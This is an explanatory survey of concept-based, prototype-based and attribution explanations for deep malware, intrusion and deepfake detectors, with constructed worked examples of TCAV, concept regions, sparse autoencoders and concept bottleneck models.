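# Concept-based and prototype-based explanations for experts who use deep security models

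## Security models, their expert users, and the kinds of explanation

Deep learning means training neural networks with several layers on large sets of examples. Researchers and companies use it to detect malware, network intrusions and phishing pages. A detector takes in a description of a program, a stretch of network traffic or a web page, and outputs a class, usually "malicious" or "benign", with a score for how strongly the input points to that class. The output does not include a reason for the classification. Several families of methods try to explain it, and they differ mainly in whether they refer to single input features, properties that mean something to an expert, or similarity to stored cases.

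Security models take quite different inputs, as shown by the four published detectors that Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) rebuilt for their experiments in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*. Drebin+ works on Android apps and receives thousands of yes-or-no entries that record whether the app requests a given permission, calls a given function of the Android system (an API call), or contains a given network address. Mimicus+ receives 135 properties of a PDF file, such as the number of fonts. DAMD takes the raw instructions of an Android app, up to about 520,000 of them, instead of hand-picked properties. VulDeePecker takes snippets of C or C++ source code, cut to 50 tokens, and classifies them as "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable".

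For network traffic, the unit is often a flow, a summary of one exchange between two machines that includes its start time, duration, ports, and packet and byte counts. Some intrusion detectors learn only from normal traffic. One is Kitsune, which *Evaluating The Explainability of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) describes as the most cited deep detector with open code. It consists of neural networks trained to reproduce normal traffic, and its anomaly score rises when they reproduce new traffic badly. Someone has to choose the score that triggers an alert. Phishing detectors may combine the characters of a web address with the text and images of the page.

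### Who reads the explanation

Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems, must close each alert those systems raise or escalate it for a fuller investigation. They receive many alerts and have little time for most of them. An explanation helps if they can read it quickly and it bears on whether to close or escalate the alert.

Once the detector flags a program, a malware analyst instead wants to know what the program does and which malware family (a group of malicious programs with shared code or origin) it belongs to. A useful explanation points to a place in the code or names a behaviour that the analyst can then confirm or rule out. The engineers who build or maintain the detector ask about the model and only indirectly about the program. They want to know whether the model learned the signs of an attack or some accident of how the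 data was put together.

Researchers often blur these roles. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), a review of explainable machine learning in security, groups both kinds of analyst as "model users", separate from "model designers". Of the 75 studies it classified, 58% offered support to users and 22.3% to designers. Six studies treated user and designer as the same person, 17 named no intended reader, and only 14% of cases included a study with users. The review also counts attackers among the readers of explanations. It reports an attack on malware detectors in which explanations guided the choice of features for a hidden trigger. The attack succeeded up to three times as often as one without explanations.

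### One app, explained in three ways

Suppose an employee installs a free torch app on an Android phone, and a deep detector flags it as malicious with a score of 0.97. The app requests permission to send text messages and read the state of the phone, and its code looks up the country of the SIM card. The app and all the numbers are fictitious, but the features are realistic. Warnecke and colleagues found that these features consistently scored high in malicious Android apps, and linked them to malware families such as FakeInstaller, which takes money from victims by secretly texting premium-rate services.

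| Kind of explanation | What the expert would read about the torch app (constructed) |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | SEND_SMS +0.41; getSimCountryIso +0.22; READ_PHONE_STATE +0.17; address of an advertising server +0.06; touchscreen −0.05 |
| Concept-based | "Sends text messages without the user's action" 0.93; "collects data that identify the phone" 0.88; "controls the device remotely" 0.04 |
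| Prototype-based | Nearest stored case: a known FakeInstaller sample, similarity 0.87; nearest benign case: a messaging app, similarity 0.31 |

The explanation in the first row is the closest to the detector's input, but it leaves the analyst the most to work out before deciding. Ordinary messaging apps also request SEND_SMS, so the SOC analyst has to recognize that a torch app has no reason to. The second row includes that inference. Its stronger claim can be wrong in more ways, because permission to send messages does not show that the app ever sends one. The third row does not explain why the samples are alike, but it gives the malware analyst a candidate family and a known sample to compare with the new one.

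A concept here is a property that is meaningful to experts and coarser than a single input feature, such as "encrypts user files". Related literature uses the word in two other ways. *Concept drift* is a change in the data over time that makes a trained model less accurate, as when attackers change their tools. The term does not refer to named behaviours. In logic, *concept learning* is the search for a formal definition that covers a set of positive examples and excludes the negative ones. It produces a formula in a logical language, whereas the methods here start from a neural network and look for expert terms that fit it.

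Recent systems for Android describe an app's behaviours rather than listing its permissions. *From Signals to Behaviors* (2026) describes PRAXIS, which collects permissions, entry points, interactions with system services, sensitive API calls and the names of functions in native code. A language model proposes behaviours that these jointly suggest, and PRAXIS checks each one against the code. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TraceRAG*, also use a language model to find and describe behaviours in an app's Java code. They report 96% accuracy in detecting malware and 83.81% in identifying the behaviour, so a system can be right that an app is malicious and wrong about what it does. Even a correct list of behaviours doesn't show whether those behaviours led a separate deep detector to flag the app.

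### Post-hoc explanations and models explainable by design

A post-hoc method explains a model that was already trained without it. The torch detector, for example, can be any network, and a second procedure examines it afterwards to produce one of the rows above. A model is explainable by design if it computes its prediction from the same quantities that it shows as its explanation. A small decision tree is the simplest example, because the path from root to leaf is both the computation and the explanation. Two kinds of deep learning model aim for the same property. Concept bottleneck models first predict named concepts and then predict the label from those concepts alone, while prototype networks compare an input with learned typical cases.

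The term "white-box" is confusing because it is used in two senses. Nadeem and colleagues call a model "white-box" if a person can follow it, while Warnecke and colleagues call an explanation *method* "white-box" if it uses the network's internal parameters. A method that is white-box in the second sense still gives a post-hoc explanation of an opaque network.

### Feature attribution and where it fails experts

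Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its influence on one prediction, positive if the feature counts towards the predicted class and negative if it counts against it. It is the most common kind of explanation in security research and the baseline that concept-based and prototype-based explanations have to improve on.

The simplest method takes the gradient, that is, how much the output would change for a tiny change in each feature. Integrated Gradients refines this. It starts from a baseline input $x'$, for instance an app with every entry set to zero, moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, and adds up the gradients of the model $f$ along the way:

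$$r_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of feature $i$. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead passes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, and keeps the total constant. These methods all need the network's parameters, while LIME, SHAP and LEMNA need only its outputs. LIME switches off features at random, records how the model classifies each altered copy of the input, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The formula's coefficients are the scores. SHAP does the same but takes its weights from game theory, treating the features as players who share a payout. LEMNA, designed for security, fits a mixture of linear formulas.

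In 2019 it was unclear which of these methods suited security data. Warnecke and colleagues ran the six methods on their four detectors and judged them by six criteria: descriptive accuracy, sparsity, completeness, stability, efficiency and robustness to attack. To test descriptive accuracy, they deleted the features that a method ranked highest and measured how fast the detector's score fell. A fast fall means the method has found features that matter to the model. To test stability, they repeated each explanation and counted how many of the top features recurred. The table gives averages over the four detectors.

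| Method | Uses the network's parameters | Detector's score as top features go (lower is better) | Overlap of top features between runs | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | yes | 0.431 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | yes | 0.454 | 1.000 | 0.05 |
| Gradients | yes | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LIME | no | 0.582 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| LEMNA | no | 0.702 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | no | 0.823 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

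The differences are large enough to change what an analyst reads. On one malicious app, LRP marked 14 instructions as relevant and LEMNA marked 2,048. On DAMD, the top 50 features from two SHAP runs on the same app barely overlapped (0.007). SHAP also returned only zeros for one benign app. A few features make an app look malicious and a great many make it look benign, so switching features off at random almost never turns a benign app into a malicious one, which leaves the linear fit no changes in the prediction to learn from. An engineer who wants to know why a detector let something through will run into this problem more often than an analyst with a flagged app. No method met the robustness criterion, though the known attacks came mostly from work on image models and do not transfer easily to programs.

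Warnecke and colleagues recommended Integrated Gradients and LRP. Attribution served the engineer fairly well in their study, because in all four security tasks the explanations exposed features that strongly affected the prediction but had nothing to do with security, such as the number of US-letter-sized boxes in a PDF.

Later work on network traffic is less encouraging. *Evaluating The Explainability of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* compares SHAP with TRUSTEE, a method that trains a decision tree to imitate the whole detector, on recent deep detectors and the Mirai attack dataset. On a scale where 1 means that SHAP confirms every feature on the tree's path, agreement was 0.167 for Kitsune, 0.381 for HorusEye and zero for ENIDrift. The HorusEye score means little, because its tree predicted the detector's output worse than a constant guess would have. Kitsune's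 tree imitated the detector tolerably, with a fidelity of 0.786 where 1 is perfect, but it had 133,377 nodes. Pruning it to 37 nodes reduced its fidelity to 0.721. ENIDrift turns each packet into a list of 200 numbers that have no individual meaning, so an analyst learns nothing from a ranking of its features, even an accurate one.

Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024) make the broadest criticism of feature lists in *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection*. They argue that the models are needlessly opaque. On 1.2 million flows from a 5G test network, a decision tree and a small neural network both reached a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.999 (a measure suited to unbalanced data, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). On a denial-of-service dataset, the tree did better, scoring 0.997 against 0.985. They also argue that the top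 features are unstable. On the denial-of-service data, these features differed between explanation methods and between random seeds. Changing the batch size or optimisation routine also changed them, while the coefficient moved by no more than 2%. The team then trained fresh decision trees on only the three top features from earlier explanations. The coefficient stayed at 0.95 or above for one of five such feature sets on the 5G data and four of eleven on the denial-of-service data.

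They conclude that such lists have no practical value for security experts, because a list headed by "Idle Min" and "Packet Length Std" does not help anyone decide what to do after an attack.

Part of this goes too far. Two networks trained from different seeds may rely on different features, in which case their correct explanations ought to differ. Disagreement between methods on one trained network is more troubling, but the methods may be measuring different things, as Subasi and colleagues show with a toy model. Its alarm score gains 0.9 if traffic density exceeds a threshold, plus 0.1 times a measure of recent attacks. Density matters most by weight, but recent attacks matter most by gradient, because a step has a slope of zero almost everywhere. The tree's success may be due as much to the datasets as to the models. Laboratory traffic often contains shortcuts that any classifier can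 find, and nobody has shown that a small tree can replace a network that takes half a million raw instructions as input.

Only the complaint about use still holds. Subasi and colleagues advise researchers to turn to prototypes and to counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to change for the verdict to change. They tested neither, so their proposal is not evidence that prototypes avoid the same instability.

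### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can seem right to a reader and still have little to do with how the model works. In their paper on language processing, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished plausibility from faithfulness, and most later work has kept these terms. Plausibility is how right an explanation looks to a person. Faithfulness, which many papers call fidelity, is how accurately the explanation identifies what drove the model's output.

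Plausibility and faithfulness need different tests. Researchers measure plausibility by comparing an explanation with what people marked as important, or by asking people, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes. The result depends on who is asked, and *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) includes the user's knowledge and bias in the definition. Expert opinion cannot establish faithfulness, which has to be tested by intervening on the model or its input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires that the outcome of such a test could count against the explanation. One such test replaces the trained weights with random ones. When this was tried on image models, some gradient-based methods still produced much the same picture, so the picture could not have explained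 what the network had learned.

One explanation of VulDeePecker's output is plausible but false. The source code copies 100 characters into a buffer with room for 50, a classic error, and the detector correctly flags it. Integrated Gradients highlights the number tokens, which a programmer will naturally take to mean that the model compared the two sizes. The model could not have done this, because preprocessing had replaced the numbers with placeholders, and the same placeholder, INT0, stands for 50 in one line and 100 in another. An analyst who believes the explanation will trust the detector with the next buffer error for no good reason.

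Nadeem and colleagues provide the opposite case, in which explanations were implausible but faithful. They trained a detector on botnet traffic, using gradient-boosted trees rather than a deep network. The explanations gave heavy weight to a flow's start time. That is an absurd reason to call traffic malicious, and most analysts would blame the explanation. To test it, the team took a benign flow that the model had classified as malicious with a probability of 65% and moved only its start time back by four weeks. The model then classified it as benign with a probability of 94%. It had learned when the malicious traffic was recorded. Source port was another artifact of the laboratory set-up. Without these two features, the model's balanced accuracy fell from 86.4% to 74.4%, which is probably closer to its true accuracy.

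For the engineer, the odd-looking explanation is therefore often the one to keep. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the same point about explanation methods in general. The SOC analyst is in a weaker position because they have no time to run interventions and can judge an explanation only by its plausibility. Suppose the detector in the constructed example had reacted to the advertising server, because many malicious apps in its training data happened to share it. "Sends text messages without the user's action" would still be true of the torch app, and the analyst would rightly escalate. But the detector might next flag a harmless game that uses the same server.

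Explanations in fluent expert language make this harder to notice. A named behaviour is more persuasive than a row of API calls. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train large language models favours convincing explanations over faithful ones. Jacovi and Goldberg thought that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when much depends on it.

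## Testing a trained detector for concepts

Suppose an engineer suspects that a malware detector reacts to packing. A packed program carries its code in compressed or encrypted form and restores it when it runs. Malware authors pack programs to hide their contents, but makers of ordinary software also pack theirs, so a detector that treats packing as a sign of malice will raise false alarms. Feature attribution is a clumsy way to check the engineer's suspicion because usually no single input feature represents packing. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) instead defines the concept through examples. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced this post-hoc method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) and developed it on image models.

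### From examples to a score

The engineer collects a set of packed programs, $P_C$, and a set of random programs, $N$. Neither set has to come from the detector's training data. Someone has to label the examples, which is fairly easy for packing and much harder for behaviours such as "steals passwords". The sets can be small. Kim and colleagues learned some image concepts from 30 pictures each.

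Next the engineer chooses a layer $l$ of the detector, runs both sets through the network and records the activations $f_l(x)$, the list of numbers that the layer produces for each program $x$. The engineer then trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of packed programs from those of random ones. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in the space of activations, and the concept activation vector $v_C^l$ is perpendicular to it, pointing to the side of the packed programs. The original code fits a linear support vector machine by default, according to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025). A simpler way to compute the vector is to subtract the average activations of the random programs from those of the packed ones.

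The rest of the network, from layer $l$ to the output, is a function $h_{l,k}$ that turns activations into a score for class $k$, here "malicious". TCAV measures how this score changes if a program's activations move a tiny distance $\epsilon$ along the concept vector, scaled to length one:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x)+\epsilon v_C^l)-h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x))\cdot v_C^l$$

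This derivative is positive if a small step towards "packed" raises the malware score. The TCAV score is the share of all class members $X_k$ for which that is so:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}=\frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x\in X_k}\mathbf{1}\big[S_{C,k,l}(x)>0\big]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a program with a positive derivative and 0 for any other.

A linear classifier will find some boundary even between two random sets of programs, so any set of examples yields a vector and a score. Even a meaningless vector can get an extreme score. If the gradients of all malicious programs pointed the same way, practically every random vector would score either 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with fresh random examples, typically 500 times, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. They also halve the significance threshold (a Bonferroni correction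 for two hypotheses). On one image network, the test ruled out a vector for "dotted" that had scored high for zebras. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes the comparison slightly differently, as one between the concept's scores and the scores of concepts whose examples are random. That version is useful because it shows how widely the scores of random vectors vary.

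### A constructed case, and how to spoil it

In a fictitious detector, the chosen layer has only two units, while a real layer would have hundreds or thousands. Unit A's activation rises with compressed-looking bytes, and unit B's rises with the names of network functions. The average activations are (4, 1) for the packed examples and (1, 1) for the random programs. Subtracting the second from the first gives (3, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to length one. The vector points along unit A alone, as it should, because packing makes bytes look compressed.

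The engineer applies it to 200 malicious programs, which fall into three groups with different gradients. The last column of the table is for a second, worse attempt.

| Malicious programs | Gradient of the malware score (A, B) | Derivative along the clean vector (1, 0) | Derivative along the spoiled vector (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | (0.5, 0.3) | +0.50 | +0.54 |
| 120 | (−0.2, 0.9) | −0.20 | +0.60 |
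| 20 | (−0.4, 0.1) | −0.40 | −0.16 |
| TCAV score | | 60/200 = 0.30 | 180/200 = 0.90 |

With the clean vector, the score is 0.30. A step towards "packed" lowers the malware score for 140 of the 200 programs, so the engineer's suspicion was mostly wrong.

Suppose the engineer had instead taken the packed examples from a collection of malware that reports to a remote server. Most of them also contain network code, and their average is (4, 5). Subtracting the average of the random programs gives (3, 4), and the scaled vector (0.6, 0.8) points more towards network code than packing. The 120 programs in the second row change from negative to positive, and the score rises to 0.90. The engineer would conclude that the detector penalises packing and might retrain it to stop, although the detector reacts mainly to network code.

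The significance test does not detect that network code is part of the "concept", because each run used new random programs but the same packed ones. If the scores of 500 runs have a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of their average is about 0.002, so an average of 0.90 is far outside the range expected by chance. An average of 0.49 would also be significant, at 4.5 standard errors from 0.5, so significance alone does not show that a concept has a large effect.

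A better check is to sort inputs by how closely their activations align with the concept vector. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes this way using a vector for "CEO", pinstripes ranked first. In the constructed case, an unpacked network tool with activations (1, 5) has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the spoiled vector, while a packed program without network code, at (4, 1), has only 0.78. An engineer who saw unpacked tools at the top of a list headed "packed" would know that something was wrong with the concept's examples.

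An engineer can fix this by choosing the comparison set as carefully as the concept set. If the unpacked programs contain as much network code as the packed ones, their average is (1, 5) and the difference is again (3, 0). Relative TCAV, a variant by Kim and colleagues, fits the classifier between two related concepts instead of between one concept and random inputs. For packing, an engineer can also run a packing tool on harmless programs and compare each program with its packed copy. The vector may then pick up the marks of that one tool, so using several tools is wise.

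### Layers and noise

The right layer depends on the concept. Kim and colleagues tested the linear classifier at each layer on pictures it had not seen. It recognised colours well throughout the network, but did better on objects and people in the later layers. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) treats the classifier's accuracy as a measure of how far the network has encoded the concept. In a malware detector, a first layer that sees a few bytes at a time can hardly represent "encrypts user files". A vector for that concept there will capture something simpler that tends to occur with it, such as the name of an encryption function.

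*Explaining Explainability* (2024) finds three problems with concept vectors in image models. Vectors for one concept can be inconsistent between layers, different concepts can be entangled in one vector, and a vector can depend on where in the image the concept appears. Entanglement spoiled the packed example. Dependence on position probably matters for detectors that read raw bytes, because TCAV flattens a layer into one long list in which every position has its own entries. A vector learned from files with the packed section near the start may not fit files that have it near the end.

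Even with a suitable layer and good examples, the score varies between runs. *α-TCAV* (2026) traces the variance to the hard count of positive derivatives. A derivative of +0.001 counts as much as one of +5, and a slightly different vector can turn the smaller one negative. Averaging the counts over several vectors is possible but takes more computation. Martin's Cambridge thesis, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019), compared several ways of obtaining the vector for an image network. Subtracting the averages was best both for reducing variance and for resisting small changes to the examples. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2023) reports that altered concept examples can change the result, again for image models.

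### What a positive score establishes

If the derivative is positive, a tiny step along the vector from this program's activations would raise the malware score. This does not mean that the program is packed, or that packing contributed to the verdict. The 60 programs in the first row of the table count towards the score for "packed" even if none of them is packed.

To claim that the detector used packing on a particular program, an engineer has to either unpack the program and run the detector again, or remove the part of the activations that lies along the vector, and see whether the verdict changes. A derivative of zero doesn't prove that the concept was irrelevant, either. If the detector adds a fixed penalty once unit A passes a threshold, as in the toy model of Subasi and colleagues, TCAV misses a property that may have decided the verdict.

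Kim and colleagues used images to check their TCAV scores against what a network had relied on. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in captioned pictures, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They tested each network on pictures without captions, which showed how much it had depended on the captions. The TCAV scores followed these results closely. For cabs, all the networks relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, networks trained with more wrong captions relied more on the picture, and their scores for the picture were higher. The team also showed 50 people saliency maps, which are feature attributions for pixels, from networks trained at two of the caption error rates. They identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

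This is good evidence that TCAV can track what a network relies on across a class. But the experimenters had made the two concepts easy to separate. With malware, someone would first have to separate the concepts, as the packed example shows.

The same paper also describes a TCAV test on a network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm that belongs to a higher grade got a relatively high score for grade 1, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor the team consulted wanted to tell the model to give that sign less weight for grade 1. An engineer could use TCAV in the same way to look for the cause of a detector's repeated false alarms. TCAV is less useful to a SOC analyst, because a score for the whole class "malicious" does not help to close a single alert.

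### Concepts that are not a single direction

TCAV assumes that a flat surface can separate activations with the concept from activations without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that there is no reason to expect this, because a network is trained to separate its classes and never sees the concept labels. In their example of tigers, zebras, lions and cows, a network can place the four groups so that a straight line separates any one group from any other, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones.

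The same could happen with packing. Suppose a two-unit layer puts packed ransomware at (0, 0), packed installers at (4, 4), unpacked ransomware at (0, 4) and unpacked installers at (4, 0). The layer distinguishes packed from unpacked programs, since no packed group shares a point with an unpacked one. But the packed and unpacked programs both average (2, 2), so subtracting the averages gives no concept vector, and a linear classifier would also do badly.

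Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. They start from a kernel $\kappa$, a function that is large for activations close to each other and small for distant ones. For $n$ examples with the concept, whose activations are $h_i^{+}$, and $n$ without it, $h_i^{-}$, the density of the concept around an activation $h$ is

$$\rho(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\kappa(h,h_i^{+})-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\kappa(h,h_i^{-})$$

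The concept density is positive where examples with the concept are denser than examples without it. With one example at each of the four points above and the bell-shaped kernel $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is distance, a new program at (0, 1) has a density of about +0.30, because it lies near the packed ransomware. Computing the density against every example is slow for large sets, so the method fits a support vector classifier with the same kernel. The concept activation region is the part of the space where that classifier detects the concept. The TCAR score is the share of class members whose activations fall inside this region.

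Unlike TCAV, TCAR uses the activations of a layer but not the output of the network. A TCAR score of 0.9 for "packed" means that 90% of malicious programs lie in the packed region, which may simply be because they are packed. Crabbé and van der Schaar report that TCAR scores agree better with human concept annotations than TCAV scores do. This supports the claim that the region captures the concept, but it isn't evidence about whether the later layers use it. For an engineer who wants to know why the detector raises false alarms, the TCAV score is more relevant, provided the concept has a direction.

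### Sparse autoencoders

Both methods can only test concepts that somebody has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder finds candidate concepts in the activations without labels, and a person or a language model then has to work out what they mean. *Position* (2025) argues that this makes sparse autoencoders a tool for discovering unknown concepts.

They respond to the problem that single neurons often fire on unrelated inputs. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns from the recorded activations $x$ of one layer. Its encoder turns $x$ into a list of units $h$, usually a longer one, and its decoder rebuilds $x$ from them as $\hat{x}$:

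$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x+b_E),\qquad \hat{x}=W_D h+b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The first term of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the summed sizes of the units' values, which pushes most of them to zero. Suppose the activations (3, 1) are reconstructed as (2.8, 1.1), with two units active at 2.0 and 0.5. The error is 0.05 and, with $\lambda=0.01$, the penalty is 0.025. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active units and a worse reconstruction.

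*RAVEL* (2024) points out that the larger the reconstruction loss, the less faithful the method is to the model under study. The units also have no obvious meaning. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a tool for inspecting them by hand. It shows text snippets that activate a unit, lets the user try new text, and relates the unit to the classifier's predictions and errors. Other researchers use a language model to name the units. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a procedure in which the language model drafts a description from examples and then predicts which new sequences will activate the unit. The score is the share of correct predictions.

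A high score means that the name describes when the unit is active, but the unit may still play no part in any verdict. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats such units as hypotheses about a vision model, to be tested by controlled intervention. Two studies from 2025, one on Java bugs and one on faked faces, differ on this point.

### Java bugs

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) used two general language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B, without retraining them, and added ready-made sparse autoencoders for each layer. Their data were 740 buggy Java functions, each paired with its patched version, and each bug was confined to one function. For each unit, they computed the average difference in activation between the buggy and patched versions. They then trained a random forest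 (a vote among many decision trees) on the units with the largest differences to tell buggy code from patched code.

The table gives the best results by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of bugs found.

| Dataset | Bugs | Best F1 | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub-Bug Java (recent bugs from 55 projects) | 90 | 0.89 | Gemma 2B |
| Defects4J (real bugs from 17 projects) | 488 | 0.76 | GPT-2 Small |
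| HumanEval (bugs inserted on purpose) | 162 | 0.67 | Gemma 2B |

These figures are higher than those of three language models that the team had fine-tuned for the task. The highest figure is the least reliable because its test set, a fifth of 90 bugs, has only about 36 functions, so a single misjudged function changes the accuracy by almost three percentage points. The study is only loosely about security. Its introduction mentions buffer overflows and SQL injection, but the datasets collect bugs in general.

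Melo and colleagues interpreted two units themselves. A unit in GPT-2 Small was active where a function assembles a database address, in code that sometimes adds an extra slash. A unit in the first layer of Gemma 2B was active on the conditional logic of a function that chooses quotation marks. Both descriptions fit a kind of code better than a kind of error. For example, the first function still assembles a database address after it is patched.

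The team did not change any unit to see whether the prediction changed. The forest takes the units as its input, so it relies on some of them, and in that narrow sense the detector is explainable by design. But a programmer learns nothing from a list headed "unit 6111" until somebody has established what the unit stands for. As a warning, Melo and colleagues cite a finding by Heap and others that sparse autoencoders trained on language models with random weights can earn interpretability scores comparable to those from trained models. The units may therefore reflect superficial patterns in the text, and a random forest can use such patterns even if the language model has no "understanding" of bugs.

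### A deepfake detector

The second study, *The Deepfake Detective* (Sahoo and Junkin, 2025), examined a detector of faked face images. This is a security task, but results on images may not hold for malware or traffic. Sahoo and Junkin adapted the image encoder of Qwen2-VL-2B, a two-billion-parameter model for images and text, to classify faces as real or fake. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of five layers for 250 real and 250 fake faces, using the loss given above with $\lambda=0.001$.

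The autoencoders have at most an eighth as many units as the layer has activations, whereas the usual design has more units than activations. This makes it more likely that one unit has to carry several meanings. The codes are also less sparse than the paper first suggests, since it reports 5–15% active units per image in one place and about 21% in another.

To find out what the units respond to, Sahoo and Junkin added four kinds of flaw (warped geometry, inconsistent lighting, blurred face edges and mismatched colour) to ten faces, each at eight strengths. For over 80% of the units, activation hardly varied with the strength of the flaw (a correlation below 0.2). A few hundred of the 16,384 units had a correlation above 0.5. They named some of these themselves, calling one a "warping detector" and linking another to blur, and left a full labelling to future work. Genuine photographs with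 added flaws also activated the detector's flaw-sensitive neurons. This suggests that the detector reacts to the flaws themselves, so it might flag a blurred real photograph.

Sahoo and Junkin pushed selected units up or down by a factor $\alpha$ and measured the detector's accuracy. Accuracy rose to a peak near $\alpha=1.5$ and fell when they pushed the other way, so the selected units influence the output, which the Java study never tested. But the experiment does not confirm the units' names. It shows that accuracy depends on a set of units, not that the "warping detector" makes the detector flag warped faces and leaves its response to blur unchanged. Pushing random sets of units by the same amount would have been a useful comparison. It is also puzzling that accuracy could rise, since the paper describes the detector as near perfect on its training images.

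### Malware, traffic and industrial data

Few published studies apply TCAV, concept activation regions or sparse autoencoders to malware, network traffic or industrial control data. Most of the existing work is in neighbouring fields.

An older study shows that the inside of a deep malware detector can at least make sense to experts. In *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification*, Coull and Gardner (2019) of the security company FireEye examined networks that read the first 100 kilobytes of a Windows program as raw bytes. They trained three versions on 7 to 16 million files and tested them on 16.55 million newer ones. They then located the places in the files where the first layer's filters were most active and disassembled the code there, without using concept vectors. Some filters responded to letters in the names of system functions, others to sequences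 of instructions that prepare a function call.

For the network as a whole, the two researchers used a gradient-based version of SHAP on six ransomware files. The important features resembled those that experts design by hand, such as a checksum of zero or a missing signature. Instruction sequences no longer appeared among them, which again shows how much the explanation depends on the layer. Bytes near a header that Microsoft's linker writes counted towards "benign", which puzzled the researchers. They believe the network had learned to recognise the linker, since much malware is built with other tools. The experts supplied all these feature names and did not test any of them by altering a filter. The work is now outdated as a guide to detectors, but nobody seems to have followed it with a comparable study that uses concept vectors.

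Some researchers use concepts to detect attacks on image models. Kim and colleagues made a network classify noise and other pictures as zebras, and the TCAV scores for these images showed a different pattern from the scores for real zebras. *Interpretable adversarial example detection via high-level concept activation vector*, by Li, Tan and colleagues, uses concept vectors to detect manipulated images. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to detect machine-written text, a problem closer to phishing than to malware.

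In industrial control, the blog post *TCAV 101* tries TCAV on SWaT, a set of sensor records from a water-treatment plant that security researchers often use. It is a personal exercise and weak evidence. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts* (2023) is more substantial but deals with worn machine parts, not attacks. Its method would still suit security engineers. The researchers simulated vibration signals with the properties they wanted to test, so they could control what else the examples had in common. Engineers with a simulator of their plant could produce examples of "valve opens while the tank is full" in the same way and avoid the mixture that spoiled the vector for "packed".

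## Concept bottleneck models and information leakage

TCAV and related methods look for concepts in a detector that was trained without them. A concept bottleneck model makes that search unnecessary because its designers choose the concepts in advance and the model predicts the label from them alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) established the design under this name, and some recent malware and intrusion detectors contain a concept bottleneck layer.

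Concept bottleneck models appeal to analysts because the concept scores they show are the numbers the model used to predict the label. The explanation can still be false because of leakage, where a score named "encrypts user files", for example, carries information unrelated to encryption and the predicted label depends on that information.

### From input to concepts to label

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The encoder $g$ takes an input $x$, such as a program, and outputs one score per concept, $\hat{c}=g(x)$. The predictor $f$, or head, computes the label from these scores alone, $\hat{y}=f(\hat{c})$. The encoder is usually a deep network and stays opaque. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann et al., 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers, found that the head is most often linear. A linear head lets a reader see how much each concept contributed to the label. In the original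 design, every training example needs a label and a yes or no for each concept.

A fictitious malware detector with three concepts might have this head:

$$z=4\hat{c}_1+3\hat{c}_2+\hat{c}_3-4,\qquad p(\text{malicious})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The concepts are "encrypts user files", "deletes backup copies" and "contacts an unknown server". A harmless backup tool that encrypts what it stores gets scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. That makes $z=3.6+2.4+0.2-4=2.2$ and the probability 0.90, so the detector raises an alarm. An analyst reads the code, finds that the tool deletes only its own temporary files, and changes only the second score, setting it to 0. When the head runs again, $z$ falls to −0.2 and the probability to 0.45, which clears the alarm without rerunning the encoder or retraining the model.

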